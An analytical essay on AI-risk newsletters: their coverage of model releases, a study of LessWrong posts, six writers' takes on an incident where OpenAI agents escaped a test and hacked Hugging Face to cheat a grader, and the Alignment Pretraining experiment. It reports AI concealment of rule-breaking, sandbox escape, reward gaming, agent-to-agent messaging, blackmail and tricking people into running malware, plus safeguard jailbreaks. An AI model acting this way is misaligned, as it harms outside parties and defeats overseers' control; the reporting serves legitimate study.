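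In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a developer's report of its own tests on a model, for Claude Mythos Preview. Celia Ford drew on it for her Transformer article "Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules — and tries to hide it" (2026). An early version of the model had given itself permission to edit a file it shouldn't have touched, then removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model and found signs of concealment. An outside journalist could not have found that story alone, because Anthropic hadn't released the model to the public.

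Once a model is out, other people also produce news about it. Fable came out on 9 June, and by 12 June the research list in Transformer had two entries about it. One was about testers at Britain's AI Security Institute, who had got past its safeguards within hours. The other was about a well-known jailbreaker who had published the long hidden instructions that Anthropic gives the model.

SpaceXAI remains an exception. In July 2026, Transformer's staff found no safety information published with Grok 4.5, while Meta had published a fairly thorough report with Muse Spark 1.1, released the same week. The Center had made a similar complaint nearly three years earlier.

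The policy section of Transformer's email shows how quickly one model can change coverage. On 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the section had 20 lines, and none named a model. That evening Anthropic announced that the government had put Fable and Mythos under export controls, and suspended access for every customer. A week later the section had 44 lines. Nine named a model, and eight of those were about Fable or Mythos. The writers and the format were the same in both weeks.

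Mowshowitz plans his posts around model releases. In November 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 and xAI released Grok 4.1, he laid out his coverage in *AI #143*. He put Grok in the weekly update and scheduled Gemini's safety documents for Friday, its capabilities for Monday, and a model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series for Tuesday.

However, even the year's most important model releases don't always make the title, and big news about people or politics can displace them. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, but the Center didn't name it in any title that spring. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the staff put Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in the title of issue 81 and Astra in the subtitle.

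The fortnights in this count make named models look more common than usual, because the June one starts on the day of Fable's release and the November one includes new models from OpenAI and xAI. In quieter weeks Transformer led with other subjects. In the spring it led with *AI populism's safety problem*, an article on the campaign against data centers, and on 7 August it led with the White House's testing rules. A fair estimate for the genre would need a few dozen weeks picked at random.

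Writers could also have less information to draw on. In June, both newsletters covered reports that the Trump administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments. If other testers also stopped publishing, writers would depend more on what companies choose to say about their own products.

### A study of LessWrong

The nearest published measurement covers LessWrong, the forum where Mowshowitz and others cross-post their newsletters. Researchers asked whether people changed what they wrote about AI risk after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. They collected posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, and analysed 884 of them.

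They first read 20 highly rated posts and comments, then six long posts, and identified two ways of writing about risk. "Abstract" posts are theoretical arguments about future AI, such as a superintelligence that kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. "Tangible" posts are about people misusing current systems. One example they give is a report that anyone could undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200.

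They then sorted all 884 posts with software. They wrote 32 example sentences for each type and used a language model to measure how similar each post was to them. A post's score for each type was

score = 0.7 × similarity to the closest sentence + 0.3 × average similarity to all 32

and the post went into the type with the higher score. Three people also sorted 40 posts by hand and agreed on a final answer for each. The software matched that answer for 85 percent of the posts. The people themselves had agreed with one another only about 80 percent of the time before they discussed it, even with just two types to choose from. The five-class rule used for newsletters above would probably do worse.

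By the simplest measure, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 percent before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent after it. The researchers considered this an overestimate, because many posts were a mixture and the software had to put each in one category. In a stricter version, they dropped posts with low scores, keeping 55 percent, and measured how far the average post had moved from abstract towards tangible. The shift was 0.41 standard deviations after ChatGPT and 0.29 after GPT-4. They call the first "medium-to-large", but by the usual convention, in which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, it is between small and medium. The GPT-4 result was no longer statistically significant when they raised the cut-off further.

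The finding is plausible, but one of the study's example sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT by name. After ChatGPT's release, people mentioned it in all sorts of posts, including theoretical ones. Such a post would look more similar to the tangible sentences even if its argument was about a distant superintelligence. Forty hand-sorted posts are too few to rule this out. The study also has no comparison group, so other changes that year could have contributed, including the arrival of new members who had joined because of ChatGPT.

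The researchers didn't find two rival camps. When they counted all posts, 94 percent of authors had written both types. The figure fell to 2.3 percent when they counted only the clearest examples, though an author needs at least one very clear post of each type to count toward it. The Center's newsletter also mixes the two types, covering Fable and self-improving AI in neighbouring pieces.

The study's numbers can't be applied directly to newsletters. Neither of its two types covers pieces about a bill or a stock market launch, which make up the largest group of newsletter titles. "Tangible" also includes more than named models. For example, a post about terrorists using language models in general would count.

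Forum and newsletter writers also work differently. The 901 posts the researchers first collected had 454 authors, who wrote about what interested them when they had something to say. Moderators check newcomers' first posts, and members vote on posts, with more weight for members who have earned more votes themselves. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, also started its long tradition of theoretical argument about superintelligence. A newsletter has a few writers who must fill an issue by a regular deadline, so they depend much more on that week's news. If forum members moved towards real models after ChatGPT, newsletter writers probably had stronger reasons to do the same.

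The study ends in November 2023, before developers published 244-page system cards and AI agents broke into other companies' computers. Nobody seems to have repeated it for later years or applied its method to newsletters. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter would be the easiest place to start because its issues are free and numbered.

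## The tone of the newsletters, compared on a single incident

The newsletters' tone is easier to compare when they cover the same event, as most did in the summer of 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find a way to cheat on the test. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, and within days OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own.

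### Six writers on one break-in

The Center for AI Safety wrote about the break-in in three consecutive issues, starting with *AISN #78* on 4 August. Clark covered it in issue 466 of Import AI and its aftermath in *Import AI 467*. Transformer's 7 August email has several news entries on it and a page of reactions. Leicht used it as the starting point for *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, and Mowshowitz wrote several long posts about it. Jordan Schachtel (2026), who publishes The Dossier, a Substack newsletter on politics and technology, dismissed the alarm as a panic.

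The judgements in the table come from a close reading of a few pieces by each writer, and another reader might disagree with several of them. Schachtel's row covers only his headline and subtitle. The writers also had different facts available, since Clark wrote soon after OpenAI's admission and Mowshowitz was still writing after outside investigators had published their findings at the end of August.

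| Writer | Strength of claims | Extinction or loss of control | Stated uncertainty | Policy demanded | Humour or sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | strong | loss of control, with catastrophe as a possibility | little | a deliberate slowdown | none |
| Transformer | moderate | mostly in quotations | some | public rules from Congress | dry |
| Mowshowitz | very strong | both | some, about polls | investigations of AI companies | constant |
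| Clark | strong | loss of control | a lot, about the pace of AI | tools for slowing AI down | playful |
| Leicht | strong | misuse, and too much state control | some | divided control over AI | ironic |
| Schachtel | strong, in the other direction | only to dismiss it | none | none | scare quotes |

The Center's staff made the plainest claim about what the break-in proved, writing in bold that "The attack demonstrates misalignment", meaning that the agents did something their makers hadn't intended. The evidence supports this in a limited sense, because nobody had told the agents to leave the test. It doesn't show that they had aims of their own, since OpenAI had set them the task they were cheating on. Clark blurred the difference between acting without instruction and having aims when he wrote that the system hacked its way out "of its own volition". Leicht wrote "Without instruction",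 which is about as much as anyone knew.

The Center for AI Safety's staff later changed their account of the motive without saying so. On 4 August, and again two weeks later, they wrote that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. On 1 September they reported that the agents had been looking for information about the automatic grading system so they could trick it. By then OpenAI had published its technical report, and so had METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

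Transformer's staff claimed less and criticised more quietly. They reported that OpenAI had discovered an "agent takeover" of some of its internal systems several weeks before the break-in, adding, "It kept training and evaluating the models anyway." Mowshowitz was far less restrained about the 91-page report by METR and Redwood. In a passage quoted by Platformer, Casey Newton's technology newsletter, he wrote that if somebody had posted the story on LessWrong, readers would have found it "too on the nose, the humans too blind and stupid". Schachtel was just as sure of the opposite, and wrote in his headline that the panic "Doesn't Hold Up To Scrutiny".

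The Center was more careful about extinction than its reputation suggests. None of its three accounts uses the word. The closest any of them comes is saying that future models "could take actions that cause catastrophe for humans" if they pursue goals determinedly and aren't fully aligned with human interests. Clark only hinted at the larger danger. Under the label "total LessWrong victory", he recalled that AI safety people had worried online about this kind of behaviour for years, and asked what else they might be right about. It's a good question, but correctly predicting that AI agents will cheat on tests is only modest evidence that AI will kill everyone, which depends on many further steps.

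Transformer mostly left the subject to the people it quoted. Senator Chris Murphy thought the news "should scare the hell out of everyone", and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon compared AI models to life forms that might copy themselves and spread like an infection. Mowshowitz writes about extinction directly and often. He described a congressman who had changed his mind about AI as "existential risk pilled". Leicht, by contrast, expects people with bad intentions to get hold of powerful models and governments to respond by giving intelligence agencies control over AI, which he worries could lead to "dangerous and self-entrenching power concentration".

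Clark was the most open about his doubts, though they concerned the future of AI and not the break-in. In issue 467 he covered an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors rejected both attempts, and Clark concluded that "the singularity could be delayed". In the next item he reported that an OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. He wrote that AI may be starting to show creative intuition, or may just be very good at problems that people have already defined.

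Leicht rejected an argument that he admitted was tempting, that the technology should be spread more widely because the worst incidents had come from the organisations most careful about safety. He called this "dishonest rhetoric", because the others didn't have such dangerous models yet. Hashim, in *The AI slowdown is coming*, conceded at the end of July that his hopes for an international deal might look "hopelessly optimistic or naive. Perhaps it is." Mowshowitz had doubts about polls that showed a sudden swing against AI. "I notice I am skeptical that the full extent here survives adjustment for salience," he wrote, meaning that people may answer differently when a subject is in the news. The Center's staff often write "could" and "may", but they forecast flatly that "By default, capabilities will outrun attempts to improve model security."

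Coverage of another incident that summer shows how much the hedging depends on the writer. During a test at Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to trick real people into approving and running malicious software. Transformer's staff passed on the institute's advice to interpret this "with caution and nuance" and its admission that it hadn't expected behaviour this severe. Leicht wrote only that Anthropic's systems "are launching cyberattacks" from inside the institute's testing environments.

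The writers' policy demands differ more than their level of alarm. The Center's staff wanted AI companies to go slower, and warned of many more escapes "unless AI development is deliberately slowed down". Clark supported a smaller step, reprinting an open letter, signed by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, that asks the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown in case one is needed. He called such statements "an essential prerequisite" for discussing the problem. Hashim wanted Congress to write the rules on testing models, and argued in a separate article that companies should solve alignment before training more powerful systems.

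Leicht thought strict government control was inevitable and called his attitude "optimistic fatalism". He proposed dividing the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the administration and Congress, and between government and outside groups. In the autumn, Mowshowitz welcomed an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. "We all agree that this is a good move," he wrote, and he couldn't find anyone in the companies or the safety groups who objected.

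The humour in these newsletters is a poor guide to how alarmed the writers were. Clark introduced the break-in as "Less of a warning shot and more of a warning kaboom". Leicht wrote that the agents had hacked Hugging Face "to cheat on their cybersecurity homework". Mowshowitz compared people who blame the break-in on poor engineering to townspeople who blame a fire on badly chained dragons and carry on breeding them. Transformer's staff joked through the order of their quotations. Straight after roon's fears about digital infections, they quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a "cool use case" in which ChatGPT makes a podcast about your children's day for the drive to school, followed by the animator Alex Hirsch's reply: "What if you just talked to your children."

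The Center's staff made no jokes, and they made the most far-reaching demand of the six. Mowshowitz joked the most and was also the most frightened. Readers who assume a light tone means a writer isn't worried would misjudge several of these newsletters.

### The case against "rogue AI"

Schachtel claims in his subtitle that "all five incidents trace back to the same company." By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests. If he meant Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models, he was partly right. Transformer reported the same day that Irregular had worked with both Anthropic and Meta, and that a spokesperson had attributed Meta's breach to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's.

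This explanation fits OpenAI less well. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's researchers said in a talk on 5 August that agents in different test environments had been leaving messages for each other since May. On 4 July the agents caused a service outage, and OpenAI removed the access they had gained, repaired the system and continued training. One contractor's mistake wouldn't explain why OpenAI kept training after its own warning. It also wouldn't show that the agents' behaviour was harmless, only that somebody should have contained it better.

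Other sceptics make a stronger case about OpenAI. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* first objects to the phrase "rogue AI" because OpenAI had turned off the model's safety mechanisms for the test, to find out how far the model could go. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, makes the same point much more sarcastically. He describes OpenAI as a company "hemorrhaging money" that "accidentally" failed to secure its own hacking software and got enormous publicity as a result. He puts "accidentally" in quotation marks but gives no evidence of intent in that passage.

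The risk writers had already reported the fact these sceptics rely on. The Center's staff wrote on 4 August that the models' guardrails were off, and Clark mentioned "reduced cyber refusals", OpenAI's own, milder description. Without refusals, a model will carry out the hacking it has been told to do, but the two sides disagree about whether this also explains an attack on a company outside the test. The Center's September account counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' view, because the agents' records showed that some recognised the attack wasn't what the evaluators intended, and most of those involved went ahead.

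Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, carried the most original criticism, which was about how OpenAI described the incident. OpenAI could have described a badly configured test, but it emphasised how capable and persistent its models were. Lawfare wrote, "The apology doubles as an advertisement". OpenAI also signed up Hugging Face, the victim, as a customer for the defensive use of its models. The criticism is a fair reading of OpenAI's interests, but it leaves open whether the description was accurate. METR and Redwood, who weren't selling the models, also described a capable and persistent group of agents.

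Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes a newsletter about technology and work, is the scholarly sceptic. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, he thought the AI story of the summer should have been the uncertain finances of companies about to sell shares to the public. He has also explained what an "agent" is. An ordinary computer program sends a language model a prompt describing the problem and what has happened so far, and asks what to do next. The program carries out the suggestion, adds the result to the prompt, and asks again. A "swarm" of agents is many such loops. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport calls the actual explanation of OpenAI's swarm "relatively mundane".

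Newport's account is useful because it dispels the idea that something woke up inside the machine, but few of the risk writers had claimed that. They worried that when a company runs enough of these loops with a capable model, the loops can break into another company without anyone noticing for days. A simple mechanism doesn't make such a break-in less likely, and might make it more likely, since anyone with a good enough model could write the program.

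Some of the argument is about wording. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected to the phrase "going rogue" because he thinks that describing AI as if it were human makes it harder to control. Fortune (2026) added that such language is convenient for AI companies, because people who think the agents act on their own may stop holding anyone responsible. The Washington Post's editorial writers, whom Transformer quoted, preferred "lab leak" to "escape" because "leak" places the blame on whoever should have prevented it, while "escape" implies that the AI wanted to get out.

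Seth's main opponent was Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who wrote a popular summary of the two reports. Patel called the agents a "civilization" and described them as "giddy with excitement". Seth replied that AIs "do not experience anything", and Patel defended his language as natural. The Center's staff, who reported the exchange, declined to take sides on consciousness and wrote that the behaviour was a severe risk either way. Mowshowitz sided with Patel. He thinks treating agents somewhat like people is the best way to predict what they'll do, and that going slightly too far is usually a small mistake.

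Both sides could be right, since Seth is talking about blame and consciousness and Mowshowitz about prediction. The law already combines the two views in its rules for people who keep wild animals, under which a tiger's owner pays for the damage it does even though the tiger acts by itself. In the week of 31 July, Transformer published an article in which Gabriel Weil argued that AI companies should face similar liability rules.

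### What the risk writers answer

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, concedes several points to the sceptics. It accepts that OpenAI may have botched its test environment, that AIs have been cheating on benchmarks for years, and that the incident could be called a victory for AI in cybersecurity, since Hugging Face used a different AI to investigate the attack. Alexander still thinks that people who describe the break-in as anything but a misaligned AI going rogue are "missing the point". In one sense the model did only what OpenAI had told it to do, which was to answer the question. Alexander assumes that nobody thought to tell it not to hack other AI companies for the answer key.

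Alignment researchers have long worried about this, because nobody can list every forbidden method in advance. The same is arguably true of any badly specified software, but such software usually fails in ways its owner can foresee, whereas OpenAI's agents found a route that the company's own security staff hadn't.

In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander also recalled that people used to call AI risk implausible because it would require companies to "magically" obtain billions of dollars of computing and "magically" scale AI up a thousandfold. Companies later got the billions by ordinary means. It's a good point about forecasting, but it doesn't show that the next thing someone calls magical will happen too.

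Newton argued in Platformer that the break-in seemed to meet one of OpenAI's tests for "critical" hacking abilities, which is whether a model can find and use unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Under OpenAI's safety policy, if the company develops a model with such abilities, it will "halt further development" until its safeguards are good enough. Newton asked OpenAI whether the break-in met the test, and the company didn't answer. His argument doesn't depend on whether people describe the agents as having escaped or leaked.

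Mowshowitz was less patient with people who said the agents' behaviour was entirely predictable. He agreed that it was, but couldn't see why that should comfort anyone, because he also expects AI to go wrong in worse ways as it improves. Predictability would be reassuring only if the companies had used it to prevent the break-in.

### General commentary in September

Writers outside the genre had noticed the break-in well before September. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called it "the first truly concerning security breach" involving AI. At the end of August, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described it as "a canonical event for frontier AI". Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* begins by complaining how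 hard it is to respect an industry in which a key company is called Hugging Face, but it takes the incident seriously enough to report the technical findings.

The larger change came after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September over the risk of human extinction. Matthew Yglesias, who writes Slow Boring, a popular Substack newsletter on American politics, "honestly didn't think much of it" when he saw the news. Six days later, Yglesias (2026) explained why this had been a mistake in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*.

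Yglesias had known the subject too well to see why this was news. He had interviewed the journalist Kelsey Piper about AI safety in March 2021 and had long known that many people at the leading AI companies thought their work might kill everyone. Most of his readers didn't know this or didn't believe it. They assumed that anyone who really thought AI was so dangerous would stop building it, so they took the warnings for marketing or a political manoeuvre. Coxon did what an ordinary person would expect a frightened employee to do. According to Yglesias, the Hugging Face break-in and Patel's summary of it had already made the danger feel more real.

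His opinion of the risk therefore hardly changed, but he changed his mind about whether a general audience would listen. He is also milder in tone than most writers in the genre. He thinks there is a "non-trivial chance" of catastrophe and says he isn't trying to convert sceptics. But he asks them to argue about the risk itself, because too many of them argue that the people who worry about it are strange. He grants that they are, but writes, "So what?" Only an eccentric would have devoted a career to superintelligence ten years ago, he says, and those eccentrics have since shown foresight and become very rich.

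Shor's polling, which Mowshowitz quoted in the autumn, suggests that Yglesias judged the audience correctly. Sixty-four percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80 percent expected widespread job losses within five to ten years. But the polls can't separate the effect of newsletters from that of a resignation that every major news outlet covered. Yglesias credits the news, a podcast and one blog post.

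The sceptics found a larger audience in September too. The Daily Wire, a conservative news and opinion site, asked why Anthropic, a few months before selling shares, would warn on national television that its product might eliminate humanity. It compared this to Taco Bell launching a burrito by explaining what it will do to your intestines, implying that the warnings must serve some other purpose.

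Mowshowitz argues that companies trying to spread fear as marketing wouldn't discourage their staff from voicing it, and worried employees wouldn't feel they had to resign in order to speak. He bases this partly on interviews by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which former employees outnumber current ones. But the open letter on pacing AI weakens his case. Its signatories include current chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive, and it warns that AI could develop "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. Staff at these companies can evidently say a good deal in public when their leaders agree with them.

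### Studies that score tone

A few posts by six writers can't establish the tone of a whole genre. Researchers have used software to assess thousands of newspaper and social media texts at a time, usually with sentiment analysis, in which a program rates each text from negative to positive. The program may count words that a dictionary lists as good or bad, or use a model trained on examples people labelled by hand.

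Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, found that thirty years of New York Times articles were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, contrary to the common belief that journalists have always been gloomy about it. Some worries, including loss of control, had nevertheless grown in the most recent years studied. Garvey and Maskal (2020) also analysed the sentiment of news about AI and reported in their title that it "Does Not Support Claims of Negative Bias".

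*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. Coverage grew tenfold, and journalists linked AI more closely to dangers and risks. They also quoted experts and political leaders more, so some of the darker tone may have come from the people they quoted.

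Social media users were more cheerful at first. Leiter and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 300,000 tweets from the first two and a half months of ChatGPT and found mostly positive sentiment, with joy the most common emotion, though it was already declining. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) collected 33,912 Reddit comments and found that technical communities were more polarised about AI than non-technical ones. The nearest equivalent for forums is the LessWrong study, which classified the kind of risk people wrote about, not how they felt about it.

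These studies address only part of what sceptics say about the press. In AI Panic, Weiss-Blatt has reviewed ten studies of media coverage, but a program that rates how positive an article is can't detect the false balance she complains of. An article that quotes one optimist and one pessimist would be rated neutral whoever they were.

Nobody seems to have published a study that scores the sentiment of AI newsletters. The usual software would probably misread them, rating Clark's "total LessWrong victory" as good news and taking Altman's "cool use case" as Transformer's own enthusiasm. Mowshowitz would be the hardest case, because he quotes so many people he disagrees with. A useful study would have to separate quotations from the writer's own sentences, then have at least two people rate the same passages to see how often they agree about what is a joke.

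## Whether newsletter text enters training data and affects models

Companies can train language models on any public newsletter post, and most AI-risk newsletters are free to read. Outsiders don't know how much of this text the models were trained on, because the leading developers don't publish full lists of their training data. Researchers have shown that text about AI can change how a small model answers test questions, but they used documents that other models wrote for the experiments.

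### From the inbox to the training data

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a large body of text that developers collect mostly from the web. The web copy of a newsletter issue can enter this corpus if a crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) finds it and it passes the developer's filters, but the copy emailed to subscribers doesn't.

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, when building training data. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), its pages are mostly in English, and its crawler favours sites that many other sites link to. That preference helps a well-known forum like LessWrong more than a small newsletter that few sites link to.

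Paywalls keep little of this genre out of training data because the leading writers hardly use them, but some writers ask visitors to sign up even for free posts. *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) argues that some coverage of the Hugging Face break-in was too alarmist, but visitors who haven't subscribed see only four paragraphs before a request for their email address. A crawler would collect Hanania's comparison with testing cars after removing the seatbelts, but not the rest of his argument. Anyone can read Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, on how models learn to cheat, without signing up. If sceptics required sign-ups more often than worried writers, training data would tilt towards worry, but two posts are too few to tell whether they do.

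Substack also has a setting labelled "Tell AI tools not to train their models on your content." According to PupuWeb's how-to guide *Worried About Substack Using Your Data?*, it adds an instruction to the site's robots.txt, a file in which site owners ask crawlers to stay away. Crawlers can ignore the request, and Substack warns that the setting only affects AI tools that respect it. Substack also warns that opting out may make a newsletter harder to find in AI search results, which gives writers who want to influence people a reason to leave the setting off.

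The rival newsletter host beehiiv uses the network provider Cloudflare to block chosen crawlers before they reach a site, whether or not they obey robots.txt (*How to control which AI crawlers access your content*). Few site owners have even used robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away. Cloudflare found that 37 percent of the 10,000 most popular domains on its network had a robots.txt file, and that 7.8 percent of those files, or about 3 percent of the domains, disallowed OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. Even fewer disallowed Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

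Writers who opt out on Substack haven't opted out anywhere else. The Center for AI Safety also posts issues on LessWrong and the EA Forum, Clark puts Import AI on his older website, and Mowshowitz has copies on WordPress and LessWrong. Each site has its own crawler rules. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each copy of a Mowshowitz post had a 30 percent chance of getting into a corpus. The chance that at least one of the three got in would be

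1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 66 percent

The real gain is probably smaller, because a filter that rejects one copy would usually reject the others too.

Those filters remove most of what crawlers collect. According to ZeroEntropy's *Common Crawl*, developers usually keep the languages they want, drop blocked addresses and repetitive pages, use a classifier to select text resembling a reference collection such as Wikipedia and textbooks, and then remove near-duplicates. ZeroEntropy estimates that 1 to 5 percent of the original volume remains, though this is a vendor's rule of thumb. The Center's tidy summaries would probably pass such a classifier more easily than Mowshowitz's posts, which are full of other people's tweets.

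Near-duplicate removal should also reduce the three copies of a post to one, even if Mowshowitz corrected a few errors in one of them. Cross-posting makes a post more likely to enter the training data, but shouldn't triple its weight unless the developer's duplicate check is poor.

### How large the share could be

Nobody seems to have published a study measuring how much text in training corpora comes from Substack or from these newsletters. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* analysed the websites behind C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl with 156 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but it came out in 2021, two years before most AI-risk newsletters started. One person's blog can evidently get through C4's filters. Willison, a programmer, used a tool the Washington Post later built for looking up individual sites in C4 and found that his blog supplied 189,767 tokens, which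 was 0.0001 percent of the total and ranked it 106,649th among all sites.

Only a rough estimate is available for the newsletters. Mowshowitz has written nearly 200 weekly updates since February 2023 and usually publishes five posts a week, or about 1,000 posts in total. English text has about four tokens for every three words. Dolma, an open corpus that Soldaini and colleagues published in 2024, has three trillion tokens.

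1,000 posts × 6,000 words = 6 million words

6 million words × 4/3 = 8 million tokens

8 million ÷ 3 trillion ≈ 0.0003 percent

The 6,000-word average is an assumption, and his weekly updates are probably much longer. An average of 15,000 words would raise his share to about 0.0007 percent, still less than a hundred-thousandth of the corpus, though he is one of the most prolific writers in the genre. Dolma is too old to contain most of these posts, so the comparison only shows the scale.

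That share could still matter, because most of a corpus has nothing to do with AI. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model has to draw on what it has read about how AIs behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to remove everything about AI from a web corpus, and their deliberately broad filter flagged 9.3 percent of it. The share that describes how advanced AIs might misbehave must be far smaller. If it were 0.1 percent, which is a guess, a corpus the size of Dolma would contain three billion tokens on the subject, and Mowshowitz would have written about one in every 375 of them.

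Detailed writing on a particular named model is scarcer still, and few people will have written as much about Claude Mythos as Mowshowitz has.

### The experiment on self-fulfilling misalignment

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because they were trained on text that describes AIs behaving that way. Alex Turner argued for it in a March 2025 essay, and Anthropic has since adopted a version of it. After Claude tried to blackmail people in tests, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* adds that Anthropic's researchers suspected science fiction in particular. This explanation places the origin of the problem outside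 the company, although Anthropic also admitted that its own later training hadn't improved the behaviour.

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than frontier models. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens, and only the text about AI differed. One model got ordinary web text. Another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 percent extra documents, which showed AIs misbehaving in one case and behaving well in the other.

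AI models wrote these extra documents, nearly 15 million in total, in the style of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. One of the documents about misbehaving AI is a news feature in which an AI monitor notices a security flaw and keeps quiet.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad option, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

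Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from AI safety texts. Of these, 2,671 draw on sources such as the Redwood Research and Anthropic blogs, podcast transcripts and "AI 2027", and the extra documents cover the same scenarios. The other 1,503 draw on a textbook by Hendrycks and have no matching documents.

The last column of the table shows scores after post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For that test, the researchers also told each model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

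| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Misbehaving AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AIs added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

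Documents about well-behaved AIs cut the score from 45 percent to 9 percent. They lowered it about as much on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. Post-training narrowed the gap between the models trained with and without these documents from 36 points to 25.

The 45 percent score is less alarming than it seems, because random guessing between two options would score 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary text was close to guessing. It was also the most inclined to choose an option by its position, which pushes a score towards 50. The rise to 51 percent may therefore mean that the model had no clear view of what an AI would do, rather than having learned to be bad. The 74 percent for documents added at the end is much harder to explain that way.

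The results for documents about misbehaving AIs are also inconsistent after post-training. The model trained on these documents throughout misbehaved less than the one trained on ordinary text (21 percent against 34). The model stayed worse only when the documents came at the end of training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, but they say they lack a clear explanation.

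The row with AI text removed is the most relevant to newsletters because it is the only one that tests text from the real internet. The filter dropped any page that mentions "OpenAI" or "Anthropic", which would include almost every issue of the newsletters described here. The lower score suggests that ordinary writing about AI pushed the model towards the bad answers. But the filter also dropped technical articles about machine learning and stories about dangerous robots, so it is unclear how much each kind of writing contributed. After post-training the difference was only six points.

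Post-training can also produce a low score without special documents. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size that Tice and colleagues tested for comparison, scored 8 percent with the same instruction, although its developers had used a different recipe and none of these documents. Tice and colleagues' own best model, which combined the filter with the well-behaved documents, scored 7 percent. The score therefore depends heavily on post-training, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their safety data for that stage mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not deception or power-seeking by the AI itself.

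They also tried fiction, rewriting public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a loyal AI companion and making other stories about a virtuous character. These worked much worse than the short, dense documents. If the pattern holds for newsletters, Clark's summaries of papers would affect a model more than his short stories. But the dense documents also resembled the test questions more closely, which may explain the difference.

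Other tests in the study showed that the protection was limited. When the researchers trained their models further on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on documents depicting good behaviour. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. In the Alignment Forum abstract of *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers wrote that after harmless extra training, models drifted back towards the behaviour they had learned before post-training. They report no such drift in the revised paper.

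The study's researchers acknowledge other limits. They trained each model only once because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance between training runs. They also didn't use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and which frontier developers rely on. The tests had models pick answers from a list, which is very different from deciding whether to break into another company's computers.

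### What later experiments found

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, repeated part of the experiment on a more realistic model. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents. One version got documents about well-behaved AIs, one got documents about misbehaving AIs, and one got no extra documents. All three then went through reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

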